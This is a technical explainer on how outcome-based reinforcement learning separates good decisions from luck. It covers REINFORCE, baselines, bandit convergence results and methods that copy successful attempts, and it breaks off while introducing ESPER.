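# When outcome-based reinforcement learning learns good judgment and when it learns luck

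## Decisions, outcomes and luck: the quantities involved

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what happened, and adjusts itself to make actions followed by high scores more likely and actions followed by low scores less likely. Nobody shows it the correct action. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends only on the final result, such as whether the program won a game, got the right answer to a math problem, or made money on an investment. The approach has long been used in games and control, and it is now a standard stage in training language models.

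A result depends on both the quality of the choices and luck, such as the deal of the cards or an opponent's mistake, and a single result isn't enough to separate the two. Many results can help, because luck tends to average out while the effect of a good choice persists. But a learner gets only a finite number of results, and each one changes its behaviour.

### One training step

A training step begins with a situation $s$. The *policy*, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, gives each possible action $a$ in that situation a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The program draws one action at random according to these probabilities, the action has its effect, and further situations and actions may follow until the attempt ends. One complete attempt is an *episode*, or a *rollout* in work on language models. The total reward of an episode is its *return*, $G$. An *outcome reward*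 scores only the final result, so the return is a single number that arrives at the end. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly, which changes the probabilities of the actions just taken.

The classic rule for that shift is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for small neural networks. For a single action, in present-day notation, it reads

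$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more probable. The learning rate $\alpha$ keeps the step small, and $b$ is a *baseline* that the algorithm subtracts from the return to reduce noise. The action becomes more probable if the return exceeds the baseline and less probable if it falls short. Williams proved that this step, averaged over all possible episodes, follows the *policy gradient*, the direction in which the expected return rises, so the step is an *unbiased* estimate of that direction.

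The formula does not depend on why the return was high. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with Alice, who joins a soccer game with children she has never met. She makes mistakes, but a teammate happens to be very strong and scores the winning goal. If the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the update makes everything Alice did in that game more probable, including her mistakes.

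### Decision quality and luck

Suppose an agent must choose between two options, a sound one that succeeds 60% of the time and a poor one that succeeds 50% of the time. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent does not know these success rates, and its initial policy is to choose each option half the time.

The *decision quality* of an action, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is its expected return given what the agent knew when it acted. In the example, it is 0.6 for the sound option and 0.5 for the poor one. The *value* of the situation, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return if the agent follows its policy, here 0.55. The *advantage* of an action is its decision quality minus the value of the situation, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which is +0.05 for the sound option and −0.05 for the poor one. *Luck* is the return that occurred minus the expected return of the action taken,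 $G - Q^\pi(s,a)$. Every return in the example is therefore the sum of value, advantage and luck.

| Choice and result | Share of episodes | Return | Value | Advantage | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound option succeeds | 30% | 1 | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.40 |
| Sound option fails | 20% | 0 | 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.60 |
| Poor option succeeds | 25% | 1 | 0.55 | −0.05 | +0.50 |
| Poor option fails | 25% | 0 | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.50 |

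In any one episode, luck is eight to twelve times as large as the advantage, which is the only part of the outcome worth learning. Learning from outcomes can work only because the luck for each option averages to zero over many episodes.

Decision analysts distinguished the quality of a decision from its result long before the distinction mattered for neural networks. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, hold that information which arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to the quality of that decision. People have trouble ignoring such information. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that relieves pain and adds five years of life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The mean rating was 0.85 when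 the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds in the two descriptions were identical. Across 140 such pairs of ratings, the students rated the decision higher when it succeeded in 44.3% of pairs, higher when it failed in 9.3%, and equally in the rest. The sample was small, but a pre-registered replication with 692 online participants, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), also found the effect.

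The students were wrong to judge by outcomes because they already knew the odds. A reinforcement learner does not know the odds and can learn them only from outcomes. Baron and Hershey allow for this case with the example of a deck of cards. Drawing cards can teach someone the proportion that are red, unless they already know the deck is an ordinary one and put each card back. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes can inform in this way only within a series of similar decisions, never in a single one, a restriction that matters a good deal for machines.

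A policy learns good judgment when it shifts probability towards actions with a higher expected return, and it learns luck when it shifts probability because of accidents that will not recur. The two can look identical during training, since in both cases the policy repeats whatever went well.

### Two options, one try each

Suppose the learner tries each option once, and the two results are independent. Only the sound option succeeds in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases, and only the poor one succeeds in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. In the remaining 50%, both succeed or both fail. So when the results differ, they favor the poor option 40% of the time.

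REINFORCE updates after every episode rather than after a pair of results. For a choice between two actions, Williams shows that one version of the rule without a baseline reduces to $\Delta p = \alpha\, r\,(y - p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the sound option, $r$ is the reward, and $y$ is 1 if the agent chose the sound option and 0 if it chose the poor one. Suppose $p = 0.5$ and the learning rate is 0.1. A success with the sound option raises $p$ to 0.55, a success with the poor option lowers it to 0.45, and a failure changes nothing. These three events have probabilities of 30%, 25% and 45%, so the average change is +0.0025, which is in the correct direction, but each success moves $p$ by twenty times that amount.

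A baseline improves on this. With $b = 0.55$, the value of the situation, a failure also moves the policy, away from whichever option failed. The steps shrink to between 0.0225 and 0.0275, roughly half their former size, while the average change stays at exactly +0.0025. In practice the algorithm has to estimate the value, often with a second network, the *critic*, that learns to predict it for each situation. Even with a perfect critic, luck still has a large effect on the updates. In the example, 45% of them move the policy towards the poor option, because the sound option failed or the poor one succeeded.

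### The policy's randomness and the world's

Two episodes from the same starting situation can end differently because the policy sampled different actions or because the environment responded differently to the same actions. Williams lists three sources of randomness: the input the environment presents, the output the policy samples, and the reward the environment returns for that input and output.

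Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, build the distinction into an equation. Their starting point is a fair lottery in which two people each pick their favourite numbers and one of them wins a million dollars. The picks had the same expected reward, so the difference lies entirely in the draw. They then treat the world as a second player, "nature", whose moves decide which situation comes next, and they show that the return of any episode satisfies

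$$G = V^\pi(s_0) + \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t A_t + \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t+1} B_t.$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, $A_t$ is the advantage of the action taken at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. $B_t$ is nature's advantage, which measures how much better or worse the next situation was than the average expected after the agent's action. Pan and Schölkopf call the sum of the $A$ terms skill and the sum of the $B$ terms luck.

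Their definition of "luck" is narrower than the one above, and the difference is considerable in long episodes. Suppose a program opens a proof with the right idea but randomly samples a wrong sign ten lines later. In the equation, that error is a negative advantage for the later step, so it counts as a lack of skill. For the opening move it is bad luck, because the return was lower than the expected return after that move. An update based on the final result makes both the error and the good opening less probable. The policy's own randomness can therefore mislead the learner even in a deterministic environment.

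Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measures the two sources separately for language-model agents, programs that work through a task by calling software tools. One episode may run into a failed call, a rate limit or a mistaken grade that another episode is spared. Sakib calls the full list of such accidents the schedule, $\omega$, and the policy's own draws $\xi$, and splits the variance of the reward $R$ accordingly:

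$$\sigma^2_{\text{env}} = \mathrm{Var}_\omega\!\left(\mathbb{E}_\xi[R \mid \omega]\right), \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{pol}} = \mathbb{E}_\omega\!\left(\mathrm{Var}_\xi[R \mid \omega]\right).$$

The "luck share" is the first part as a share of the total. The second part contains both skill and the interaction between the policy's actions and events outside its control, so Sakib warns against taking the name to mean that the second part is pure skill.

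The size of that interaction can be calculated for the two options. The variance of the reward is 0.2475. Suppose a schedule fixes in advance, independently for each option, whether it would succeed in a given episode. The schedule then accounts for 0.1225 of the variance, a luck share of about one half. Most of the other half also reflects chance rather than judgment, because it comes from episodes in which exactly one option was going to succeed and the policy happened to draw that one or the other. The real difference in quality between the options accounts for only 0.0025 of the variance, or 1%.

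Distinguishing the sources of luck is useful because they have different remedies. Repeating a task always gives new samples from the policy and takes only some computing time. It gives new samples from the world only if the world can be rerun, as in a simulator. An election or a harvest can't be rerun, so a hundred forecasts of the same election are all scored against the same result.

### Language models with checkable answers

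The 1992 equations also apply to language models, with different terms. The situation is a prompt $x$. The policy assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026). *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a fixed checking procedure gives a set reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. The gradient in *Sparsity Curse* (2026) is Williams's estimator with a response in place of an action and an optional baseline $b(x)$ for each prompt. Many current systems compute the baseline from a group of rollouts of the same prompt, as in group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

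In its pure form, this setting removes one of the two sources of chance. *F-GRPO* (2026) uses rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is correct, and gives each prompt a success probability under the current policy. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the checker as deterministic, for example a symbolic verifier or a set of software tests. The prompt and response then determine the reward, so all remaining variation comes from the policy's sampling. If we treat the whole response as a single action, its luck is zero. The individual steps within the response are still subject to luck, since a wrong argument can lead to the right number and a good one can end in a slip.

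Outside that setting, randomness in the world affects returns again. Sakib's agents encounter faulty tools and grading errors, and *Soft-SVeRL* itself addresses tasks for which exact reference answers may be missing or insufficient. *Probe with Participation Trophies* studies an extreme case where the training procedure stays the same but the reward no longer indicates whether the response is correct. If such a reward is a coin toss, every response has the same expected return and an advantage of zero. Returns then differ only by luck, but the algorithm still updates the model.

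### When accidents fail to cancel

A learner could average out luck if it could repeat every situation without limit in a world that stayed the same. Actual training may include only a few episodes per situation, so a handful of results decides which way the policy moves. If returns have high variance, even many episodes can leave it unclear which of two options is better, particularly when one rare gain or loss outweighs hundreds of ordinary results.

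Delay makes learning harder, because everything that happens between an action and the final result adds variation to the single number the learner learns from. Williams found the version of REINFORCE for whole episodes especially slow, which he attributed to its spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past steps. He also assumed that the probabilities governing inputs and rewards stay constant over time. When they change, an action that used to be sound may become poor, and the older results that the learner needs to average out luck no longer reflect current conditions.

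Some decisions occur only once. When a company enters a merger or a government signs a treaty, nobody will observe the alternative under the same circumstances. According to Baron and Hershey, learning from outcomes depends on a series of similar decisions. A one-time decision doesn't provide that series, unless the learner can find other decisions that are similar enough to use instead.

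## What an unbiased policy gradient guarantees and what it does not

On average, REINFORCE steps in the direction that increases expected reward. The proof is short, but it depends on conditions that many training systems don't meet. Even a system that meets them all can finish a training run preferring the wrong option, because the individual steps in a run can differ from the average.

### Why the average step is right

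Take a single decision in a situation $s$. The expected return under the policy is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a),$$

and the learner can't calculate the gradient of this sum directly, because it doesn't know $Q$. It can only draw actions and observe returns, so it needs the gradient in the form of an average over its own draws. The log-derivative trick provides that form. Since $\nabla \ln \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, we can write $\nabla \pi$ as $\pi \, \nabla \ln \pi$, and then

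$$\nabla J = \sum_a Q\,\nabla \pi = \sum_a \pi\, Q\, \nabla \ln \pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G\, \nabla \ln \pi\,\right].$$

The last step replaces the unknown $Q$ with the observed return $G$. The two differ by luck, which averages zero for every action.

For an episode with several decisions, the probability of the whole episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the derivative because they don't contain $\theta$. What remains is

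$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G \sum_t \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The learner therefore needs no model of how the environment works.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the return adds a term whose average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,b\,\nabla \ln \pi\,\right] = b \sum_a \pi\, \frac{\nabla \pi}{\pi} = b\,\nabla \sum_a \pi = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The action probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to zero. The baseline may differ between situations, but it can't depend on the action, because then it couldn't be factored out of the sum. This condition needs care when the baseline is computed from a group of rollouts and includes the return of the rollout being scored, since that return depends on the action.

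### Conditions that training often breaks

The learner has to draw its actions from the policy it is updating, because the expectation weights each action by its current probability. $G$ has to be the full return, because a return that is cut short or completed with a critic's estimate can have a different average. The environment has to respond during training as it will after training. The proof holds for any reward, so following an unbiased gradient of a faulty score produces a policy that is good at earning that score.

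Reusing samples breaks the first condition. Rollouts take a lot of compute, so many systems take several update steps with each batch, and after the first step the batch comes from an outdated policy. In the two-option example, let $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ be the probability of the sound option. Then $\nabla \ln \pi$ is $1-p$ when the learner chooses the sound option and $-p$ when it chooses the poor one. Suppose the learner collected a batch at $p = 0.5$ and has since moved to $p = 0.7$. The correct average step is now +0.021. The old batch, without a baseline, gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.085, which is four times as large and points towards the poor option. This happens because the batch contains more poor choices than the current policy would make, and each one that succeeds pushes the learner towards the poor option. Weighting each sample by the ratio of its new probability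 to its old one (1.4 for the sound option, 0.6 for the poor one) restores the average step to +0.021.

These ratios become erratic when the two policies differ a lot, so the widely used algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) clips them. With a limit of 20% either way, a sample stops contributing once its action's probability has moved more than 20% in the direction its result favours. In the example, both options are past the limit, so with a baseline between 0 and 1, PPO ignores successes of the sound option and failures of the poor one. It still counts failures of the sound option and successes of the poor one, which both push the policy towards the poor option. Clipping is meant to keep the policy close to the one that collected the data, but the average clipped step is no longer the policy gradient.

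A dropped discount factor is harder to notice. Many algorithms maximise a return discounted by $\gamma$ per step, and the correct gradient of that return contains the discount twice, once inside $Q$, where it shrinks rewards that come long after an action, and again as a weight $\gamma^t$ on the whole contribution of the action at step $t$. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all of them leave out the $\gamma^t$ weight. Only one of the eight accompanying papers mentioned the omission.

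Nota and Thomas prove that the resulting average step need not be the gradient of any function. Their counterexample has two decisions in a row. With probability $\sigma(\theta_1)$ the first leads on to the second, and with probability $\sigma(\theta_2)$ the second earns a reward of 1, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as for $p$ above. The average step has the two components

$$F_1 = \gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2), \qquad F_2 = \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2).$$

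If $F_1$ and $F_2$ formed the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of $F_1$ with respect to $\theta_2$ would equal the derivative of $F_2$ with respect to $\theta_1$. The first is $\gamma$ times the second, so they differ whenever $\gamma$ is below 1.

Nota and Thomas also construct a case in which the error is severe. The policy has one parameter and must use the same probabilities at every step. Always choosing the first action earns rewards of 1, −2 and 100, in that order, while always choosing the second earns −1, 2 and −100. With $\gamma = 0$, each decision gets credit only for its immediate reward. The first decision moves the policy towards the first action, the second moves it twice as strongly towards the second action, and neither gets credit for the 100. The policy therefore ends up always choosing the second action, for a total of −99, the worst possible return. This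 failure is not due to luck, because the calculation uses exact expected updates. Nota and Thomas add that similar cases exist at more usual discounts such as 0.99 if episodes are long. The problem disappears in one-step episodes and when $\gamma = 1$. Algorithms that omit the weight have still worked well in practice, and Nota and Thomas leave open why.

### The luck that a baseline leaves behind

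Suppose every condition holds. The learner in the two-option example starts at $\theta = 0$, where it chooses each option half the time, and uses a step size of 1. Without a baseline, each success moves $\theta$ by 0.5 towards the option that produced it. Successes with the sound option make up 30% of episodes and successes with the poor one 25%, so the average step is 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.025 towards the sound option.

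Averaging over a batch reduces the noise. The variance of a single step is 0.55 × 0.25 − 0.025² = 0.1369, so the standard error of the mean over $n$ episodes is $\sqrt{0.1369/n}$. This error falls to 0.025, the size of the average step, at about 219 episodes. Using the value, 0.55, as the baseline reduces the variance to 0.0613 and the number of episodes needed to about 98. At either batch size, roughly one batch in six still points towards the poor option.

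All the noise that remains after subtracting the value is luck. The advantage contributes 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 when the learner chooses the sound option and (−0.5) × (−0.05) = 0.025 when it chooses the poor one, so each episode's update is the correct step plus or minus half the luck. No baseline set before the outcome can reduce this noise further, because such a baseline is a constant once the learner has acted, and subtracting a constant shifts the possible returns without bringing them closer together. Any such baseline therefore needs at least 98 episodes at this point in training. Using fewer episodes requires information that arrives after the decision and explains part of the result.

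### Early results choose the later data

A policy's early episodes change what it tries later. If the poor option succeeds three times in a row for the learner above, the probability of the sound option falls from 50% to 38%, 29% and then 24%. The learner then tries the sound option less often, which leaves fewer chances to correct the mistake. If that probability falls to 10%, a batch needs about 275 episodes for its average step to equal one standard error, even with the value as baseline.

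*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied this self-reinforcement in *bandits*, problems with a single decision among several options, called arms. The rewards in its examples were fixed, so the only randomness was in which arm the policy drew. The paper mostly used *natural policy gradient*, a variant that for these policies divides the step by the probability of the action taken, so rare actions cause large steps.

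In their first experiment, three arms pay 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy starts by choosing them with probabilities of about 1%, 12% and 88%. They calculated the baseline that minimizes variance, then ran the algorithm with baselines one half above and one half below it. Variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, and these two baselines are equally far from its minimum, so they give the same variance as well as the same average step. Yet some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the arm that pays 0.7, while all 15 with the higher baseline reached the best arm.

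The difference comes from the sign of the update. When the baseline is low, even a mediocre reward exceeds it, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took. Chung and colleagues call this behaviour *committal*. When the baseline is high, most rewards are below it and the policy moves away from the action it just took, which can slow learning but makes the policy less likely to get stuck.

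A second experiment uses two arms with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. This is equivalent to using no baseline with rewards of 2 and 1, which is an ordinary situation even though −1 would be an odd baseline to choose. Drawing either arm then makes that arm more likely to be drawn again. Out of 100 runs of 200 steps, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worse arm at three increasing step sizes. Chung and colleagues prove that some runs will never recover. Each draw of the worse arm moves the parameter by at least a fixed amount, so during a streak of such draws the probability of drawing the better arm shrinks exponentially. The sum of these probabilities over all later steps is therefore finite, which leaves a positive probability that the better arm is never drawn again.

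The minimum-variance baseline fully prevents this failure in the two-arm problem, but it can fail with three arms. Chung and colleagues prove that when the arms pay 1, 0.7 and 0, a policy trained with this baseline has a positive probability of settling on a suboptimal policy. The baseline can fall below 0.7, and drawing the second-best arm then makes the policy more likely to draw it again. With a baseline between the best and second-best rewards, the gradient estimate has higher variance, but the policy converges to the best arm with probability 1. Placing the baseline there requires already knowing most of what the learner is trying to learn, so the result is more a warning against judging baselines by variance alone than a practical method.

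Their proofs don't extend to longer tasks, but an experiment in a small maze of four rooms showed the same pattern. Two nearby goals were worth 0.6 and 0.3, and a distant one was worth 1. With the minimum-variance baseline lowered by 1, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal, even though it updated from exact expected returns. Higher baselines kept the policy more random and tended to earn higher returns, although those runs didn't fully reach the best policy.

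Another remedy is to collect the data with a second policy. Chung and colleagues show that if this policy's probability of trying each arm doesn't shrink too quickly, and the learner reweights the samples as described above, the learner converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline. The result holds even when rewards are noisy. The drawback is that the second policy keeps trying arms the learner already has reason to avoid.

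### What the convergence proofs add

Some of the same researchers later proved that natural policy gradient does reach the best arm with probability 1 if the baseline is the true value of the situation (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*). The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance, which has no upper bound with or without it. If the learner sees each arm's true mean reward, no update makes the policy worse, at any constant learning rate. When rewards depend partly on luck, a bad result from a good arm can move the policy the wrong way. The proof then requires a learning rate proportional to the size of the chosen arm's true advantage, which the learner doesn't know.

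In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call that baseline unrealistic and study the plain policy gradient without a baseline. Earlier theory guaranteed only that, with a suitably shrinking learning rate, the method would approach a point where the gradient is zero. They call this guarantee extremely weak for bandits because the gradient is zero at every policy that always picks the same arm, including the worst one. They prove that a small constant learning rate leads to the best arm with probability 1. As the policy becomes more certain, its steps shrink, and the probability of any arm falls no faster than about $1/t$ after $t$ steps. Because the sum of $1/t$ over all steps is infinite, unlike the sum of an exponentially shrinking series, the policy keeps trying every arm and always has more chances to correct an unlucky start.

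Under the condition stated in the follow-up paper, the learning rate has to stay below $\Delta^2/(40\,K^{3/2}R^3)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference between arms' mean rewards, $K$ is the number of arms and $R$ is the largest possible reward. For the two options, this limit is about 0.00009. At that rate, the policy would need roughly 750,000 episodes to raise its probability of choosing the sound option from 50% to 90%.

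The follow-up, *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025), removes the limit by proving that any constant learning rate, however large, leads to the best arm with probability 1. The proof assumes bounded rewards, no two arms with the same mean, and a separate parameter for each arm. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies that score arms by a weighted sum of their features, under conditions on those features. Both results are for bandits, and Mei, Dai and colleagues say theirs doesn't immediately carry over to tasks with several steps.

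Their experiments show that convergence can take more than a million steps. They ran a four-arm problem for a million steps, ten times at each of four learning rates. At rates of 1 and 10, every run found the best arm quickly. At 100, one run was still far from it at the end, and at 1,000, three were. Most of the other runs at those two high rates got closer to the optimum than any run at the low rates. A large learning rate therefore mostly helps, but runs that go wrong early can stay wrong for a very long time.

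Later work measures this loss as *regret*, the total reward missed by not always choosing the best arm. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, found a sharp threshold for the step size with two arms, proportional to the gap between their mean rewards. Regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps when the step size is below the threshold, but can grow much faster, as a power of that number, when it is above. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, puts the threshold at the gap itself, which is 0.1 for the sound and poor options. The step size of 1 used above corresponds to 0.5 in Lattimore's notation, five times the threshold.

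The problem gets worse with more arms. Lattimore analyses a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm on a problem with several bad arms and two good ones that pay almost the same on average. As the policy quickly drops the bad arms, the probabilities of the two good arms rise unequally. Unless the learning rate is at most about the square of the gap between the good arms' average payoffs, the policy effectively picks one of them at random before it has the evidence to tell them apart. Regret then grows linearly with the number of steps, even over a very long horizon. Lattimore suspects that three arms are too few to produce this effect. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) proves that a learning rate on the scale of the squared gap also keeps regret low in discrete time, but calls the requirement disappointing.

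The difference between the limit and a finite run is also easy to estimate for the two options. Treat $\theta$ as a random walk with average step $m$ and average squared step $v$. Starting from 50/50, the chance that the policy reaches 90% on the poor option before it reaches 90% on the sound one is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2mL/v}}, \qquad L = \ln 9 \approx 2.2,$$

because the ratio $m/v$ hardly changes along the way. At a step size of 1 this gives about 30% without a baseline and about 14% with the value as baseline. *Small steps no more* guarantees that the plain learner without a baseline will eventually recover, but training may stop before it does. A step size of 0.1 lowers the chance without a baseline to about 1 in 3,000. The policy then needs some 1,300 episodes to reach 90% on the sound option at the average pace, compared with about 130 at a step size of 1.

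## Methods that copy successful attempts

The simplest way to learn from outcomes is to keep the attempts that turned out well and imitate them. This *filtered imitation* needs a set of attempts, a way to tell good results from bad ones, and ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce examples. It doesn't need a critic or a baseline. For language models, the method is usually called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. The model attempts each task several times, a checker discards the failures, and the model trains on the rest. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this a standard way to train language-model agents. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) describes a version with several rounds, in which a small model first imitates a stronger model's successes, then explores on its own, adds its new successes to the training set, and trains again.

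Like REINFORCE, the filter scores each attempt as a whole, so the model learns nothing from the good steps in a failed one. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* manually analyzed 20 attempts and found that even in failed attempts, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes.

### What one round of copying achieves

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes the objective of this kind of training as

$$\max_\pi \sum_\tau \mu(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\ln \pi(\tau),$$

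where $\tau$ is an attempt, $\mu(\tau)$ its probability in the collected data and $R(\tau)$ its reward. If rewards are 0 or 1, the failures drop out, and the best the model can do is match how often each action occurs among the successes. Bayes' rule gives that frequency. If $\pi_0$ is the policy that collected the data, the copy chooses

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

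In the two-option example, the sound option accounts for 30 of every 55 successes, so a policy that copies successes chooses it 54.5% of the time. The policy's success rate rises from 55% to 55.45%, which is 9% of what it would gain by always choosing the sound option. A larger data set reduces the random variation around 54.5% but doesn't raise the average.

It stops there because copying maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward, and the bound is accurate only close to the old policy. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives the bound from the inequality $u \ge 1 + \ln u$, where $u$ is the ratio of an attempt's new probability to its old one. A policy that never chose the poor option would succeed 60% of the time, but its bound is minus infinity because it gives probability zero to some of the successes in the data.

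Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves an exact version of this. Copying successes maximizes a first-order estimate of the improvement, subject to a limit on how far the policy may move. The data determine the limit through what Russo calls action-influence, the variance of the success probabilities across actions divided by the square of their mean. For the two options, action-influence is (0.05/0.55)² = 0.83%. Russo proves that the relative improvement and the size of the policy change (measured by the $\chi^2$ divergence) both equal action-influence, so the policy hardly changes when the actions have similar success probabilities. Exact copying never lowers the probability of success, even in a random environment, as long as the outcome is binary and the filter keeps exactly the successes.

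The result also depends on how often whoever collected the data chose each option. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, tested an option that succeeds with probability $1-p$ against one that succeeds with probability $p$, in data that contain the better option only a fraction $p$ of the time. With $p = 0.1$, successes of the better option make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the data, and so do successes of the worse one (0.9 × 0.1). A policy that copies these successes therefore picks each option half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. Always picking the better option would succeed 90% of the time. Copying still does much better than the 18% success rate in the original data, which is consistent with Russo's guarantee.

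### Repeating with fresh data

If each new policy collects the next batch, every round multiplies the odds of the sound option by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The probability of choosing it passes 90% after 13 rounds and 99% after 26, and it converges on 100% if the sampled frequencies exactly match the underlying probabilities.

Russo shows that the first gradient step on a fresh set of successes points in the same direction as the policy gradient, so a learner that collects new data after every step is running REINFORCE without a baseline. If the learner instead takes many steps on one data set, it moves toward the fixed target of 54.5%, which is why the outdated batch in the previous section pulled the policy back from 70%.

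Because real batches are finite, luck can permanently remove an option. Suppose each round keeps 10 successes and the next policy copies their proportions exactly. The chance that the sound option eventually disappears is roughly 1/(1 + 1.2¹⁰), or 14%. With 50 successes per round, it is about 1 in 9,000. An option that no longer occurs in the data can't come back, because nothing forces the policy to try it. Russo mentions this risk of collapse and leaves the convergence of repeated rounds as an open question.

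### Asking for a high return

A second branch of these methods keeps all the data. It trains a model to predict the action from the situation and the return that followed. When the model is used, it is given a high return as an input. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) explains that any attempt, however bad, is a perfect example of how to obtain the return it obtained. Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021) applies this idea with the neural network architecture used in language models.

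Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data such a model chooses

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s,a)}{P(g \mid s)},$$

where $g$ is the requested return. This is the formula for copying successes, with "obtained a return of $g$" in place of "succeeded". The model favours the actions most likely to produce the requested return, and their average return plays no part.

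The same goes for any filter with a threshold. For example, half the choices in a dataset might be a sure payoff of 1, and the other half a gamble with a mean payoff of 0.6, which pays 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing.

| What the learner copies | Share of the sure option afterwards | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50% | 0.80 |
| Attempts weighted by their payoff | 62.5% | 0.85 |
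| Attempts that paid at least 0.5 | 83.3% | 0.93 |
| Attempts that paid at least 2 | 0% | 0.60 |

With the threshold at 2, every attempt that passes is a winning gamble, and after one round the policy always gambles. Keeping the best 10% of attempts has the same effect, since winning gambles make up exactly 10% of the data. More data can't help, because the filter correctly selects the option most likely to give a reward of at least 2.

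People use thresholds anyway because a well-placed one separates the options more sharply than the payoffs do, as the third row shows. Faithful copying instead scales returns to between 0 and 1 and keeps each attempt with a probability equal to its return. This preserves the expected return as the objective, and for the gamble and the sure payoff it gives the 62.5% in the second row. Russo finds that thresholds can help or hurt in a problem with 100 options. One option pays 0.9 on average and varies little, while the other 99 pay 0.5 on average, usually with results near 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds improve the policy much more than faithful copying does. Above a certain point, the filter starts to select the volatile options for their occasional large results, and the policy becomes worse than the one that collected the data.

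### You can't count on luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, examined what this does to return-conditioned models. Their gambling environment has three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. The data come from a policy that picks each action a third of the time. Of the attempts that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the sure payoff and one third won a gamble whose average return is −2.5. A model that receives the request for a return of 1 reproduces those proportions, and its average return is

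$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) = -0.17.$$

The training data includes the action that guarantees a return of 1, but the model still selects a gamble a third of the time, no matter how much data it is trained on.

Paster and colleagues then prove which goals such a model can reach reliably, assuming that it fits the data perfectly and can use the whole history of the episode. Let $I(\tau)$ be the feature of an attempt that serves as the goal, such as its return, and $z$ the requested value. The model reaches the goal reliably if and only if

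$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1},\, I(\tau) = z)$$

at every step. In words, the world has to behave the same way in the attempts that reached the goal as it does in general. The gambling environment violates this, because the gamble wins every time in the attempts that earned 1 and only half the time in reality. The actions in those attempts are easy to copy, but the wins that went with them aren't. In an earlier draft the condition took account of only the latest situation and action. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample, and the corrected theorem uses the full history.

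The remedy that Paster and colleagues propose, ESPER, replaces the return of each attempt with an average over similar attempts. It works in three phases:

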